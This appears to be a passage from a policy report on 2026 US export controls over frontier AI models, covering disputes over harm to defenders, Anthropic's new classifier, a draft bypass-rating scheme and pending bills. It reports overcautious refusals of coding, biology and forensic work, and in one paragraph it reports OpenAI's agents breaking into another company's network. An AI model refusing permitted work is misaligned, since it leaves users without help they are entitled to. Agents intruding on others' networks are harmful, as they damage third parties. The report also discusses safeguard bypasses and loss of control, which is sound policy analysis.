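The procedures differed even more. BIS published its 2015 proposal for comment and dropped it before it took effect, so the harm was mostly predicted. The public learned of the 2026 order from the company that had to obey it. That order did cause harm, but for less than three weeks.

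The June order also worked better as a restriction, at least on the models it covered. Researchers can email an exploit, and FinFisher allegedly kept selling spyware through a front company, but a single host could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in an evening. Moussouris is right that attackers still had other models. But if GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could do the same work as Fable 5, her argument also implies that defenders who lost Fable 5 had decent substitutes, so the order harmed them less than she suggests. Glasswing partners who lost Mythos 5 had a stronger complaint, because no public model could replace it.

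After the controls ended, Moussouris added a second comparison, to 1990s encryption controls, in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition, so browsers and websites shipped weak encryption that criminals could break. The comparison is a good warning about how long a control's side effects can last, but it is a weaker analogy for the risk the models pose, because encryption mainly protects data, whereas a model like Mythos 5 can write attacks.

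### Stricter safeguards and unwritten rules

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic promised to reduce these mistakes but didn't publish how common they were. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days, some users complained that coding had become more restricted and that Fable 5 censored basic biology questions.

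Moussouris thinks this outcome confirmed her warning that "fixing" the bypass would slow defenders down. Debugging is a large part of their daily work, and most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. She also thinks every American developer now has a reason to make its safeguards oversensitive, to avoid becoming the next target.

The five senators cited a July incident as an example of the harm oversensitive safeguards can do. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's network, the victim had to use a Chinese model for its forensic work because American models refused too much of it. The senators warned that American models could come to seem unreliable because developers were "overcorrecting" in response to the government's opaque process. Such refusals work against the policy's aim of protecting American networks, though the June order can't explain all of them because developers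 had restricted security work well before then.

The dispute also led Anthropic to propose a common way of rating bypasses, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into an attack;
- how easily other people can find the technique.

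By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first of these. Agreed ratings would have given the government and Anthropic something more precise to argue about in June, though they would not bind either side. Outside assessors would need access to the evidence, because a developer rating its own failures has a reason to be lenient.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for joint research. It described these as partly a continuation of existing cooperation. Other developers can expect similar requests. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the House hearing that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any company that ignores the process in the 2 June executive order. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, but Lutnick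 has already imposed one by letter, so developers may feel some pressure to take part.

Kessler presented the controls as a step towards objective, government-wide standards. When asked whether the administration would establish public rules for evaluating frontier models, he replied, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). At the same hearing, he doubted that more regulation meant more national security.

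On 3 August the five senators asked the administration to explain its approach in writing within 30 days and to answer questions that Lutnick had not addressed in his letters. They asked what legal authority it had for restricting foreigners inside the United States, how a company could challenge a decision, and whether independent experts could help with the benchmarks. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated bypass from a fixable weakness or an unacceptable capability, and how they would treat developers with comparable models alike.

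A later bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, covers incident reporting and audits. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it would require developers to treat the theft of model weights or the loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. The government would then learn about some dangers sooner, but a narrow bypass like the one in June doesn't obviously count as either kind of incident.

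The Remote Access Security Act bears more directly on hosted models. IAPS reads the House version as broad enough to cover software used over the internet, which would in effect let BIS control access to AI models. The Senate version covers only rented computing infrastructure, and only users connected to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It also applies only to items on the control list, which no longer includes the Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights. Even if Congress widened the Senate version to cover hosted software, BIS would need a new entry specifying which models it covers before it could use the law to restrict a model.
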